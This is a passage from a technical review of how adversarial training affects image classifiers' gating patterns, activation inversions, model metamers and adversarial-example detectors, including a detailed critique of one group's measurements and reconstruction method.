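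*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence that gates carry class information in other architectures. It studied networks with several activation functions, including smooth ones that replace the ReLU's sharp corner with a curve. The researchers recorded only whether each unit's output was positive, which gives the same information as its gate. They classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, this method was about as accurate as the network itself on both MNIST and colour photographs.

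They also trained networks with a penalty for giving images of the same class similar signs. Accuracy stayed high on the training images but collapsed on new ones. This supports one assumption behind the inversion, that examples of a class share many gates in a network that generalises well.

In another test, Göring and colleagues flipped 20% of the signs at random in every hidden layer, and accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. An attacker chooses the pixel changes that do the most damage, and may need to flip far fewer signs. Keeping the signs but replacing the size of every output with a random number left a residual network (one whose layers add their results to their input) with 93–95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary fully connected ReLU network lost about 36 points in the same test on another data set, so the sizes matter in some networks.

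## Do measurements on the gates agree with the images?

Rao and colleagues judged their images by eye but also measured directly how attacks affect the gates. These measurements agree with the images in one respect: an attack disturbs a class's gates much more after standard training than after adversarial training. The measurements don't show that adversarial training makes the classes more distinct. Also, many of them come from fully connected networks, while the images come from convolutional ones.

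### Distance to a gate's hyperplane

In the fully connected networks, a picture's distance from a gate's hyperplane is the size of the pre-activation divided by the length of the gate's effective filter. For each gate, Rao and colleagues took the median distance over all the pictures. They then attacked the pictures, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and counted how many ended up on the other side of the hyperplane, flipping the gate.

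After adversarial training, many gates were further from the pictures, and fewer pictures flipped them. In the MNIST plots, the scale for median distance runs from about 0.2 to 3.5 for the adversarially trained network and from about 0.3 to 0.9 for the standard one. The scale for the share of pictures that flipped a gate goes up to 30% for the adversarially trained network and 60% for the standard one. Within each network, gates further from the pictures generally flipped less often.

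Rao and colleagues also drew the hyperplanes for a toy problem in which the class depends on whether two input numbers have the same sign. The network had three layers of four gates. Adversarial training again moved the hyperplanes away from the data, most in the deeper layers.

This distance doesn't match the attack, because it measures the overall size of a change while the attack limits the change to each pixel. If a gate is at a distance of 0.5 and its filter uses a single pixel, that pixel must change by 0.5, which the attack doesn't allow. If the filter instead has equal weights on 100 pixels, a change of 0.05 in each is enough. Dividing the pre-activation by the sum of the absolute weights would give the distance that matters for this attack.

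The distant gates may also be easier to flip than their distances suggest. When a filter spreads its weight evenly over $k$ pixels, the attack can move a picture up to $0.3\sqrt{k}$ towards the hyperplane. Nine pixels are enough to cover a distance of 0.9, and about 140 to cover 3.5. An attack aimed at one gate could therefore flip it even when the usual attack, which is designed only to raise the loss, does not.

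### Masking gates, and a weak classifier

Rao and colleagues tested which gates matter by masking a growing share of them, which presumably means forcing them off. They masked the gates with the largest median distances, those with the smallest, or a random selection, and compared the results. In the adversarially trained networks, masking by distance significantly reduced accuracy on both attacked and unaltered pictures. They concluded that the distant gates are important for robustness.

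But since accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, the test shows only that these gates matter for classification in general. A distant gate doesn't have to carry information about the class. For example, a gate with pre-activation $x_1 + 5$ is on for every picture, and no permitted attack can flip it. Forcing it off could still greatly reduce accuracy, because the value network's weights were trained with that gate on.

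The adversarially trained network in these MNIST tests classified only 66.4% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for the standard network. Some of its stability could come from gates that no longer respond to differences between digits. In the extreme case, a network whose gates never change would have no flips, but if its value network received a constant input, it would give every picture the same score. The convolutional networks would allow a fairer comparison, because their accuracies on unaltered digits were less than one percentage point apart.

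Other researchers have found similar effects in ordinary ReLU networks. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) compares the active units for an input with those for a slightly altered version of it. Adversarial training made the active units more stable around real test images, whether the alteration was random or adversarial, but made no difference around random inputs that looked nothing like the data. The stability may therefore not extend to the reconstructions, because the search starts from a blank image and can end far from any real picture.

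Attacks also affect the size of the pre-activations, which the gates don't record. According to *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations* (2019), an attack on a standard MNIST network greatly widened the range of pre-activations in its top two layers. In an adversarially trained network, the range stayed the same.

Another of Rao and colleagues' measurements is harder to reconcile with the images. They compared the effective filters with the principal components of the training pictures, the directions in which the pictures vary most, and report that the standard network's filters align more closely with these components. A reconstruction from gates is built from effective filters, so one might expect the standard network to give the more digit-like images, but they found its images less sharp. The conflict may not be real, because this comparison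 used filters from fully connected networks. The alignment score also isn't corrected for the length of the filters, so a filter with larger weights scores higher without pointing in a more similar direction.

### How many paths do two pictures share?

Counting flips treats each gate separately, but a path is active only if all its gates are on. To compare whole paths, Rao and colleagues used the neural path kernel, which multiplies the path features of two pictures and adds up the results:

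$$\Psi(x, x') = \sum_p \big[x_{i(p)} A(x,p)\big]\big[x'_{i(p)} A(x',p)\big].$$

A path contributes to the sum only if it is active for both pictures. In a fully connected network, the sum equals the pictures' pixel similarity times the number of active paths they share.

They trained fully connected networks to tell two digits apart, for six such pairs. They then summed the kernel over all pairs of pictures showing different digits, and separately over all pairs showing the same digit. The table gives the base-2 logarithms of these sums, so an increase of 1 means the overlap doubled.

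| Digits | Training | Originals, different digits | Attacked, different digits | Attacked against originals of the other digit | Attacked against originals of the same digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | Standard | 24.6 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| 3 and 8 | Adversarial | 24.8 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| 1 and 7 | Standard | 20.0 | 27.3 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| 1 and 7 | Adversarial | 22.8 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
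| 0 and 6 | Standard | 21.2 | 27.8 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| 0 and 6 | Adversarial | 22.9 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| 1 and 5 | Standard | 20.4 | 21.0 | 27.2 | 20.7 |
| 1 and 5 | Adversarial | 22.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| 3 and 9 | Standard | 23.7 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 and 9 | Adversarial | 24.4 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| 2 and 9 | Standard | 23.3 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| 2 and 9 | Adversarial | 24.0 | 24.6 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

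The attack multiplied the overlap between the digits 1 and 7 by about 160 in the standard network, but by less than 5 in the adversarially trained one. Two pairs seem to contradict this pattern. For 1 and 5, and for 2 and 9, the attack barely changed the overlap in the standard network and raised it more in the adversarially trained one.

The last two columns suggest why. In the standard network for 1 and 5, the attacked digits overlapped about 90 times as much with originals of the *other* digit as with originals of their own. The attack seems to have moved the ones onto the paths of the fives and vice versa, so the two groups overlapped with each other about as little as before.

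The comparison with the originals is therefore more informative. In the standard networks, attacked digits overlapped more with the other digit in five of the six pairs (all but 1 and 7). In the adversarially trained networks, they overlapped more with their own digit in all six pairs, by a factor of 2.5 to 5. These measurements agree with the images made from attacked examples, which were noisy after standard training but still resembled the class after adversarial training.

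Comparing totals between two networks is less reliable, because one network can have a larger total simply by having more gates on. If twice as many gates are on for both pictures in each of four layers, the number of shared paths increases sixteenfold.

Even so, unaltered pictures of different digits overlapped more after adversarial training in all six pairs, by a factor of about 7 for 1 and 7. Rao and colleagues also state that pictures of the *same* digit always overlap less after adversarial training. Their table contains an exception: the total for unaltered ones and sevens is 27.3 after adversarial training and 27.0 after standard training. On Fashion MNIST, the comparison of class 6 (shirts) with class 7 (sneakers) also breaks the general pattern.

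### Gate overlap in the convolutional networks

For the convolutional networks, Rao and colleagues used a simpler score. For each class, they counted how many examples switch on each gate. They then compared the counts of two classes by intersection over union, the fraction of the combined total that the classes share. Two classes that switch on the same gates equally often should score 100, and two that never switch on the same gate should score 0.

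The printed formula gives 50 for two identical classes, but the tables give 100, so a normalisation must be missing. If the missing step is a doubling, it affects every score equally and doesn't change which classes overlap more.

Rao and colleagues emphasise the result for the digits 0 and 1. An attack raised the overlap between these digits from 59.7 to 78.1 in the standard network, but only from 66.2 to 70.2 in the adversarially trained network. The following averages cover all ten pairs of the digits 0 to 4.

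| Training | Original examples | Attacked examples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.7 | 81.2 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial | 76.5 | 79.7 | 3.2 |

Rao and colleagues describe limiting the overlap between classes during an attack as a key feature of adversarial training. On average, the overlap does increase less in the adversarially trained network, but mainly because its classes already overlapped more before the attack. Under attack, the two networks reach almost the same average overlap, and in five of the ten pairs the overlap is higher in the adversarially trained network.

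The claims about the increase in overlap also have exceptions. For classes 2 and 3, the attack raised the overlap less in the standard network (1.7 points) than in the adversarially trained one (2.2 points). For 3 and 8 in the standard network, the overlap fell from 81.4 to 75.7, which contradicts the claim that attacks increase overlap for every pair of classes.

The score for 3 and 8 can fall even when the attack succeeds, because in a network with ten classes an attack can push the threes towards one wrong class and the eights towards another, so the two groups become less similar. In the network that could only choose between 3 and 8, the same kind of attack multiplied their path overlap by almost 6. The convolutional score compares attacked examples only with other attacked examples. Comparing attacked threes with original eights would show more directly whether the attack makes a three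 use the gates of an eight.

### Sharper images but less distinct gates

The measurements and the images disagree most clearly on the original examples, before any attack. Rao and colleagues describe the adversarially trained network's images as sharper, with more distinct class features. But in all ten pairs of the digits 0 to 4, the classes share more active gates in this network than in the standard one. The path totals, from a different architecture, point the same way.

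Both findings can be true, because the overlap score and the image depend on the gates in different ways. A gate that is on in 60% of the examples of both classes adds to the overlap but, at the 90% threshold, affects neither image. A gate that is off in nearly every example adds almost nothing to the overlap, but it affects the image because the search subtracts its filter.

How distinct the class images look also depends on what the filters contain. If two classes share 90 of 100 gates, but the filters of the other ten contain clean pieces of pen strokes, their images could be easy to tell apart. Two classes that share only 60 gates could have less distinct images if the filters of the other 40 are mostly noise. Distinct images are therefore weak evidence that the network separates the classes well.

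This matters for the digits 5 and 8, whose images are Rao and colleagues' example of a brittle representation. They don't report the gate overlap for this pair, so we can't check whether the two digits share unusually many gates in the standard network, or more than they share in the adversarially trained one.

Some outside evidence suggests that 5 and 8 are close. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues found that 5 and 8 had the most similar paths of any two digits in LeNet, an early convolutional network. Their similarity was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of about 0.5. The digit 1 was the most distinctive, averaging around 0.35 with the others. They attribute the result for 5 and 8 to the digits' similar shapes. If that is right, the similarity of the two images might reflect handwriting more than brittleness,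 and the pair should also be close in an adversarially trained network.

### Detecting attacks from the active units

Qiu and colleagues define their paths differently from Rao and colleagues. They start from the unit for the predicted class and keep the smallest set of inputs that together contribute at least half of its value. If a unit's value of 1.0 is the sum of contributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they keep only the first. They repeat this for every unit they have kept, back to the pixels. The resulting effective path depends on the weights and the size of the activations as well as on which units are on.

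A class's effective path combines the paths of all its correctly classified training images. Almost every connection in the path of a normal MNIST test image also belonged to the path of its predicted class, but for most attacked images, some connections did not. So when an attack makes LeNet classify a 5 as an 8, the image usually departs from the path of an 8 somewhere in the network. The paths of attacked images also overlapped more with the path of the network's second choice than those of normal images did, because the second choice was often the original class.

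The researchers combined these similarities into a detector and measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. For attacks that could aim for any wrong class, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on MNIST and about 0.82 to 0.89 for two larger networks trained on photographs.

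More recent detectors use similar signals. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) tracks how an image's features change from layer to layer and compares that path with the typical path for each class. Attacked images start near one class and end near another, so they don't match any class's typical path well. This mismatch was enough to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 with more than 80% accuracy.

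*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns each pass through a network into a graph. Its nodes are the units or filters with activations above a threshold, and its edges carry the weights between them. A second network then classifies the graph as normal or attacked. On CIFAR-10, it was right 96.75% to 99% of the time when training and testing used the same attack. It also worked on unfamiliar kinds of attack, with accuracies between 96.67% and 100% when it was trained only on attacks that use the first network's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse.

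These figures are probably optimistic for subtle attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the limit of 8/255 that is common for colour photographs. The tests with a single attack used only 400 images each, and the percentages in the transfer tests are consistent with as few as 60. The graphs also include the size of the activations, and Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test the detector without them, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much of an attack is visible in the on/off states alone.

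Together, these studies support Rao and colleagues' observation that ordinary attacks produce unusual internal states in networks with standard training. They also suggest why the images are noisy. If attacked fives don't match the typical pattern of any single class, the gates most of them share need not correspond to a recognisable digit.

But an attack can succeed without producing unusual internal states. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) designed attacks to fool a classifier and an activation-based detector at the same time. The detector's AUC fell to 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on pictures of house numbers and 0.37 on a third set of photographs. These values are all below 0.5, so the detector rated the attacked images as less suspicious than normal ones. The attack in Rao and colleagues' experiments did not also try to fool a detector. An attack that also tried to preserve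 a class's typical gates could produce a different gate pattern, and perhaps a much less noisy image.

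## What happens when full activations are matched instead of gates?

If adversarial training gives a network clearer class features, this should also be visible with other inversion targets. Most inversion research matches full activations, the numbers that units output, and usually takes them from a single photograph. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use ordinary networks. Most of them favour adversarial training. One measures how far a real image has to change before its representation matches that of a different image, which Rao and colleagues did not measure when they compared two synthetic images.

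### Matching one photograph from another

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. They trained it on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on a simpler version with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. Their target was the representation $R(x)$, the activations of the last layer before the class scores. They took two photographs, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$, and searched for a change $\delta$ to the source that solves

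$$\min_\delta \; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2 .$$

The search ran for 10,000 steps, with practically no limit on how much the image could change and no penalty for unnatural images. In the standard network, the result often still looked like the source photograph, even though its representation was almost the same as the target's. In the adversarially trained network, the result looked like the target whichever photograph the search started from. It wasn't an exact copy, but the object was recognisable. When the search started from random noise, the adversarially trained network again gave recognisable images, while the standard network gave meaningless ones.

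A representation with a single number is enough to show how this can happen. Take a source image with pixels (0, 0.05) and a target with pixels (1, 0.05), which differ only in the first pixel. Suppose the standard network computes $R = x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now the two pixels, and the adversarially trained one computes $R = x_1 + 0.1x_2$. In both networks the two images differ by exactly 1 in $R$, so both tell them apart equally well. The smallest change that closes the gap is very different, though:

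| Network | Result of the search | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0.01, 0.15) | 0.10 |
| Adversarially trained | (0.99, 0.15) | 1.00 |

The second result is close to the target, while the first is still close to the source because the only change needed was a slight brightening of the second pixel.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the same thing in the real networks by limiting the total size of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, and recording how close the representation could get to the target's within each limit. The standard network's representation came close to the target's while the image stayed near the source. The adversarially trained network's representation came close only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. The training limit was 3, which is only about two of the 255 brightness steps per colour value when spread evenly over a 224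 × 224 photograph in three colours. Even under tight limits, some features of the target appeared in the adversarially trained network's images.

### Why this is direct evidence about the representation

The class scores are weighted sums of the representation, so whatever happens to the representation determines the network's answer. Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the weights for classes $a$ and $b$. If the altered source comes within $\eta$ of the target's representation, its score difference between the two classes is within

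$$\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert_2 \cdot \eta$$

of the target's. When $\eta$ is small enough, the network has to give both images the same answer. If the altered source still looks like a dog and the target is a fish, the search has produced an adversarial example, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$ is an upper limit on the distance from that dog to the class "fish". This is brittleness in the sense of a measured distance from a real image.

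Judging the images by eye therefore matters less here than it does for the images made from gates. An image that looks like the source but has the target's representation is proof that the network barely distinguishes that image from the target, however the search found it. The result for the adversarially trained network is less certain, because the search failed to find a closer match but a better one might succeed.

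Direct attacks support this result. With the total change limited to 3, the standard network's accuracy on the nine classes fell from 98.0% to 4.7%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from 92.4% to 81.9%. On the full set of 1,000 classes, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs much more. The standard network classified 76.1% of unaltered photographs and 0.1% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 57.9% and 35.2% for the adversarially trained network. The reconstructions on the full data set looked much the same as those on the nine classes, so the clearer images came from the network that was worse at classifying ordinary photographs.

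Engstrom and colleagues also inverted artificial patterns and photographs from classes the network had not been trained on. Reconstructions from the adversarially trained network still resembled the targets. Its representation must therefore hold visual information beyond the training classes, so a recognisable reconstruction is weak evidence that the network has learned a given class well.

### Decoding the output scores

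Engstrom and colleagues' images have two possible explanations. The adversarially trained network's representation may contain more information about the photograph, or its gradients may simply lead a search to better-looking images. Teterwak and colleagues separated these explanations by reconstructing images without any search through the classifier. Instead, they trained a second network, a decoder, to turn a classifier's 1,000 class scores back into a 64 × 64 image. The decoder was trained on pairs of photographs and scores, against a third network that evaluated whether an image looked real and matched the scores.

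The decoder produced good reconstructions from both kinds of network. They largely preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, but often not left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects. So the standard network's scores contain much visual information, even though a plain search doesn't recover it.

The adversarially trained network still produced better reconstructions. Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 photographs and chose the adversarially trained network's image as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. Its reconstructions also had a lower perceptual distance from the originals on an automatic measure, 0.314 compared with 0.376 for the other network.

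Teterwak and colleagues also fed the reconstructions back into the classifier to see how often it assigned the same class as it did to the original photograph.

| Original photograph | Adversarially trained | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 54% | 49.3% |
| Misclassified | 35% | 29.9% |

The researchers call the adversarially trained network more stable, but the difference is only about five points in each row. With 500 photographs in all, chance could easily produce a gap that size. All four figures are also strikingly low. In almost half the cases or more, the network gave a different answer for the original photograph than for an image that was made from its own scores and looked like a faithful copy.

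Another of their tests closely parallels the images that Rao and colleagues made from attacked examples. The researchers attacked photographs in a single step, changing each pixel by at most 0.1, and decoded the resulting scores. For the adversarially trained network, the reconstructions were about as good as for ordinary misclassified photographs. For the standard network, some reconstructions changed in content, and one fire engine changed so much in colour and shape that it no longer looked like a fire engine. As in Rao and colleagues' test, the attack damaged the standard network's images more, although this test used a different target, a different kind of network and no gradient search. However, the comparison uses selected examples and gives no score for the whole set.

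### Decoding features from inside the network

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, decoded features from layers before the class scores, which are a network's final output. For each classifier, they trained a decoder with the classifier's layout in reverse, and they kept it simple so that it couldn't make up for poor features. They compared the reconstructions with the originals by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by about 3 decibels when the mean squared error halves, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

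| Network and data | PSNR, standard | PSNR, adversarially trained | SSIM, standard | SSIM, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16, a subset of ImageNet | 18.4 | 21.1 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 | 22.1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

AlexNet is an early convolutional network, and WideResNet is a residual network with more filters per layer. The advantage of adversarial training holds in all three networks, and for WideResNet it is about a third of the squared error. The gap depends on how the decoder is trained. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues added a term that rewards realistic images, the AlexNet features from adversarial training kept their lead in PSNR and SSIM but were slightly worse on perceptual distance (0.567 against 0.547, where lower is better).

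They also trained AlexNet with increasingly strong attacks to see whether more robust networks give steadily better images.

| Attack limit in training | 0 (standard) | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, % | 53.7 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| PSNR | 13.1 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| SSIM | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Perceptual distance | 0.657 | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.644 |

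Every adversarially trained version beat the standard one, but stronger training didn't always bring more improvement. Two of the three measures were best at a limit of 2 and got worse at higher limits. Reconstruction quality therefore doesn't show which of two adversarially trained networks is more robust.

### Images from a single classifier's scores

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, also from 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues returned to the older target of a high class score. Raising the score for a class on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 produced varied and fairly realistic pictures of that class, without the penalties that earlier work had needed.

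Santurkar and colleagues generated ImageNet images using a classifier that was only 45% accurate. The images got an Inception Score of 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a network built specifically to generate images. The score is higher when a separate classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the set as a whole is varied. The images did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones statistically, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain the discrepancy by saying that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to make other classifiers confident too.

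The pictures also use information from outside the classifier. Each search started from a random image with the average colours and layout of the class, which the researchers had computed from real photographs. Rao and colleagues started from a blank image, which adds no such information.

Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the features a person would. One type of adversarially trained classifier, which only had to tell horses from zebras, relied on the background, and raising its "zebra" score changed the scenery instead of adding stripes. A reconstruction can show only what the network needed for its task, and telling ten digits apart is much simpler than classifying photographs into 1,000 classes.

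### Can people recognise the matched images?

In most of these studies, the researchers judged the images themselves or used automatic scores. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead reports controlled experiments with people. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same to a person. A *model metamer* is an image that gives nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen layer of a network. The approach comes from an earlier conference paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, which matched the layers of image and audio networks in the same way.

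To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activations $A$ of a photograph at one layer, started from random noise, and changed the noise over 24,000 steps to minimise $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$, where $A'$ denotes the activations of the changing image. They kept the result only if the network put it in the same class as the photograph and if, on three separate measures, its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of randomly paired images matched each other.

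Matching activations just after a ReLU caused a problem that is also relevant to matching gates. The noise left many units off, and a unit that is off has a derivative of zero, so the gradient could not guide the search toward switching it on. Feather and colleagues solved this by treating the derivative at that layer as 1 for every unit. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by working with pre-activations, although the tanh in their loss brings back a milder version.

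The test used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dog, boat and clock. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then chose one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time, while people recognised about 89% of natural photographs in an earlier laboratory version of the task. About 20 people took part in each comparison.

For ten networks with standard training, recognition fell from layer to layer:

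- At early layers, the metamers of most networks closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them.
- At the last layers, people's answers were close to guessing. Many of the images looked like noise, though the networks still classified them as they did the photographs.

Networks trained without class labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. Networks that recognise spoken words behaved the same way, and their late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

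Adversarial training made the late-layer metamers significantly more recognisable in all five image networks tested. Training on random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit comes from the worst-case changes, not from noisy training images in general. But even the best late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than natural photographs. Having only 16 options also inflates the scores, because people can guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

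### Noise-like metamers and brittleness

When a metamer looks like noise, the network responds in the same way to that noise and to a photograph of a dog, although their pixels are very different. An adversarial example is the opposite failure, in which the network classifies two almost identical images differently. A network could in principle have either problem without the other, so a metamer that looks like noise is not evidence of brittleness, though it is easily mistaken for it. Engstrom and colleagues' test is informative about brittleness because it starts from a real image and limits the change, whereas a metamer starts from noise and can change without limit.

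Feather and colleagues found that, across 26 image networks, those that better resisted attacks also had more recognisable metamers, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a larger set of adversarially trained networks (25 in total), the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, which agrees with what Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found for decoders.

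Two variants of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well. One smooths its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other starts with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised the first one's metamers much more often, at least up to the middle layers. Because the two networks were equally robust, this difference in recognisability can't be a measure of robustness.

Feather and colleagues found that other networks had as much trouble with the metamers as people did. Networks generally failed to classify one another's late-layer metamers, except those from adversarially trained networks. The noise-like content therefore seems to reflect the peculiarities of the individual network more than the requirements of the task.

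### Newer architectures

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) extended the method to newer designs. These included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others. Metamers from the late layers of single networks were again unrecognisable.

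They then matched several networks together, taking ten steps on one before switching to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. About 25 networks not used to make an image then classified it. For layers 80% of the way through, they classified 42% of images correctly on average, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments, but the figure varied widely between the classifying networks.

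| Networks matched together | Late-layer metamers |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard training | Recognisable |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | Recognisable, with a checkerboard pattern |
| Transformers, standard training | Neither natural-looking nor recognisable |
| Transformers, adversarially trained | Natural-looking, but other networks often failed to classify them |

Two of these rows complicate the earlier account. Convolutional networks with standard training gave recognisable images when the search had to satisfy several of them together. Such networks therefore share features that people can recognise, although when the search uses just one network, that network's peculiarities dominate. Adversarially trained transformers gave images that looked natural to the researchers but often lacked what other networks needed to identify the object. Lukas and colleagues did not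 test human participants. Their main experiments used adversarially trained networks only in groups, so the results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training on a single transformer.

The method has also spread beyond images, with *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applying it to networks that process graphs.

### What a gating pattern loses

A gating pattern shows which units are on but not how strongly, and in an ordinary ReLU network those strengths can determine the answer, as in the three-unit network at the beginning. Matching gates in such a network is a weaker test than matching a representation, because two inputs with the same gates can still get different answers.

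Deep linearly gated networks are different if the value network receives a constant input. The gates' on/off states then determine the scores, apart from the small effect of smooth gates, so the gates are the proper counterpart of Engstrom and colleagues' representation.

Matching full pre-activations in a linearly gated network would tell us less than matching gates. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, and a single layer of Rao and colleagues' convolutional network has 100,352 of them for 784 pixels. Unless the filters are badly degenerate, only the original image fits them all, so an exact match would look perfect after either standard or adversarial training. In ResNet-50, many non-linear layers reduce about 150,000 colour values to 2,048 numbers, so very different images can have the same representation. We therefore can't assume that the contrast between the two kinds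 of training in ordinary networks also holds for linear gates.

The choice of layers also matters. Engstrom and colleagues matched a single late layer, where standard networks give the worst images. Rao and colleagues fixed gates in all four layers, including the first, where each gate depends on 3 × 3 pixels. Feather and colleagues found that early layers give recognisable images even after standard training. This may partly explain why Rao and colleagues' standard network produced clear digits from its original examples, whereas a standard ResNet-50 produces nothing meaningful from noise.

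The targets also differ in whether a matching image is certain to exist. One always exists for a photograph's activations, namely the photograph itself, so a poor match means the search failed. There may be no image that produces a class's dominant pattern, so a noisy result could come from either a failed search or an impossible target.

The activation studies make it more plausible that Rao and colleagues' sharper images are a real effect of adversarial training, since several methods, many networks and human participants all point the same way. They lend less support to the claim about the 5 and the 8, because no one has run the equivalent of Engstrom and colleagues' limited test on gates. One would take a real 8, $x_1$, and record the complete gating pattern $t$ of a real 5. With linear gates, a linear program gives the smallest change per pixel that reproduces the pattern:

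$$\min_{\delta,\,\varepsilon} \; \varepsilon \quad \text{such that} \quad t_i\big(w_i \cdot (x_1 + \delta) + b_i\big) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every gate}, \quad |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon .$$

A solution always exists, because the 5 satisfies the conditions, and the program finds the true minimum, so a failed search would not be a concern. But hundreds of thousands of gates may constrain the picture so tightly that matching them all means turning the 8 into a 5 in either network. It would be more useful to fix $\varepsilon$, for example at 0.1, and estimate what share of the 5's gates the altered 8 can match. If that share were much higher in the standard network for many pairs of real digits, the gates themselves would show the brittleness that Rao and colleagues inferred from two pictures.

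## Can a noisy image come from the inversion method rather than the model?

A reconstructed image depends on the search that produced it as well as on the network, and several parts of a search can add or remove noise. This effect can be large in ordinary networks. With the same weights, a standard ResNet-50 gives noise under one method and a recognisable photograph under another. Rao and colleagues, however, treat the noise in their standard network's images as a property of the network.

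### Steps that ignore the size of the gradient

Rao and colleagues' search changes every pixel by 0.1 per step, using only the sign of each derivative to choose the direction. Suppose a single gate has target +1 and pre-activation $z = x_1 + 0.01x_2$, so the first pixel affects $z$ 100 times as much as the second. The table compares one sign step from a blank image with an ordinary gradient step of the same total length.

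| Step | Image $(x_1, x_2)$ | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.101 |
| Gradient itself | (0.141, 0.001) | 0.141 |

The sign step makes both pixels equally bright, although the second contributes only 1% of the pre-activation. If retraining changed the second weight from 0.01 to −0.01, the gate would respond to real pictures almost exactly as before, but after 50 sign steps the image would be (5, −5) instead of (5, 5). In a picture with hundreds of pixels like this, each one turns fully bright or fully dark depending on the sign of a weight that hardly affects the network.

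The sign rule also hides how strongly the gates agree. In a network without biases, the image after the first step keeps only the signs of the sum of filters. Suppose this sum is 40 at one pixel and −30 at another for the original examples of a class, but only 0.2 and 0.1 for the attacked examples. With ordinary gradient steps, the image for the attacked examples would start out almost blank, but with sign steps both images have full contrast.

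The sign rule might contribute to the noise in the images from attacked examples. If an attack scatters the fives among several wrong classes, fewer gates may pass the 90% threshold, and their filters may partly cancel. The sign rule would then turn a faint image into a noisy one. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because it produced clear digits from the original examples in both networks.

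Fixed-size steps also add some noise. A pixel whose best value is 0.05, for example, keeps jumping between 0 and 0.1. Shrinking the steps towards the end of the search would fix this. To check for the larger effect, one could repeat the search with the gradient's actual values, or display the sum of filters before taking its sign.

### The starting image

Noise in the starting image can remain in the final image. With ordinary gradient steps in a linear feature network, every change to the image is a weighted sum of filters, so any part of the starting image that no filter responds to does not change. For example, if the only gate has pre-activation $x_1 + x_2$ and the search starts at (0.3, −0.3), both pixels change by the same amount at every step and always differ by 0.6. Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a blank image.

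In their backward method, Pattichis and colleagues add such invisible components on purpose, at random in every layer. They say the resulting random-looking images expose vulnerabilities in the networks. The images prove that the networks accept such inputs. But much of the randomness comes from the sampling, so the images don't show that a less random method would also have produced noise.

### How a regulariser changes the verdict

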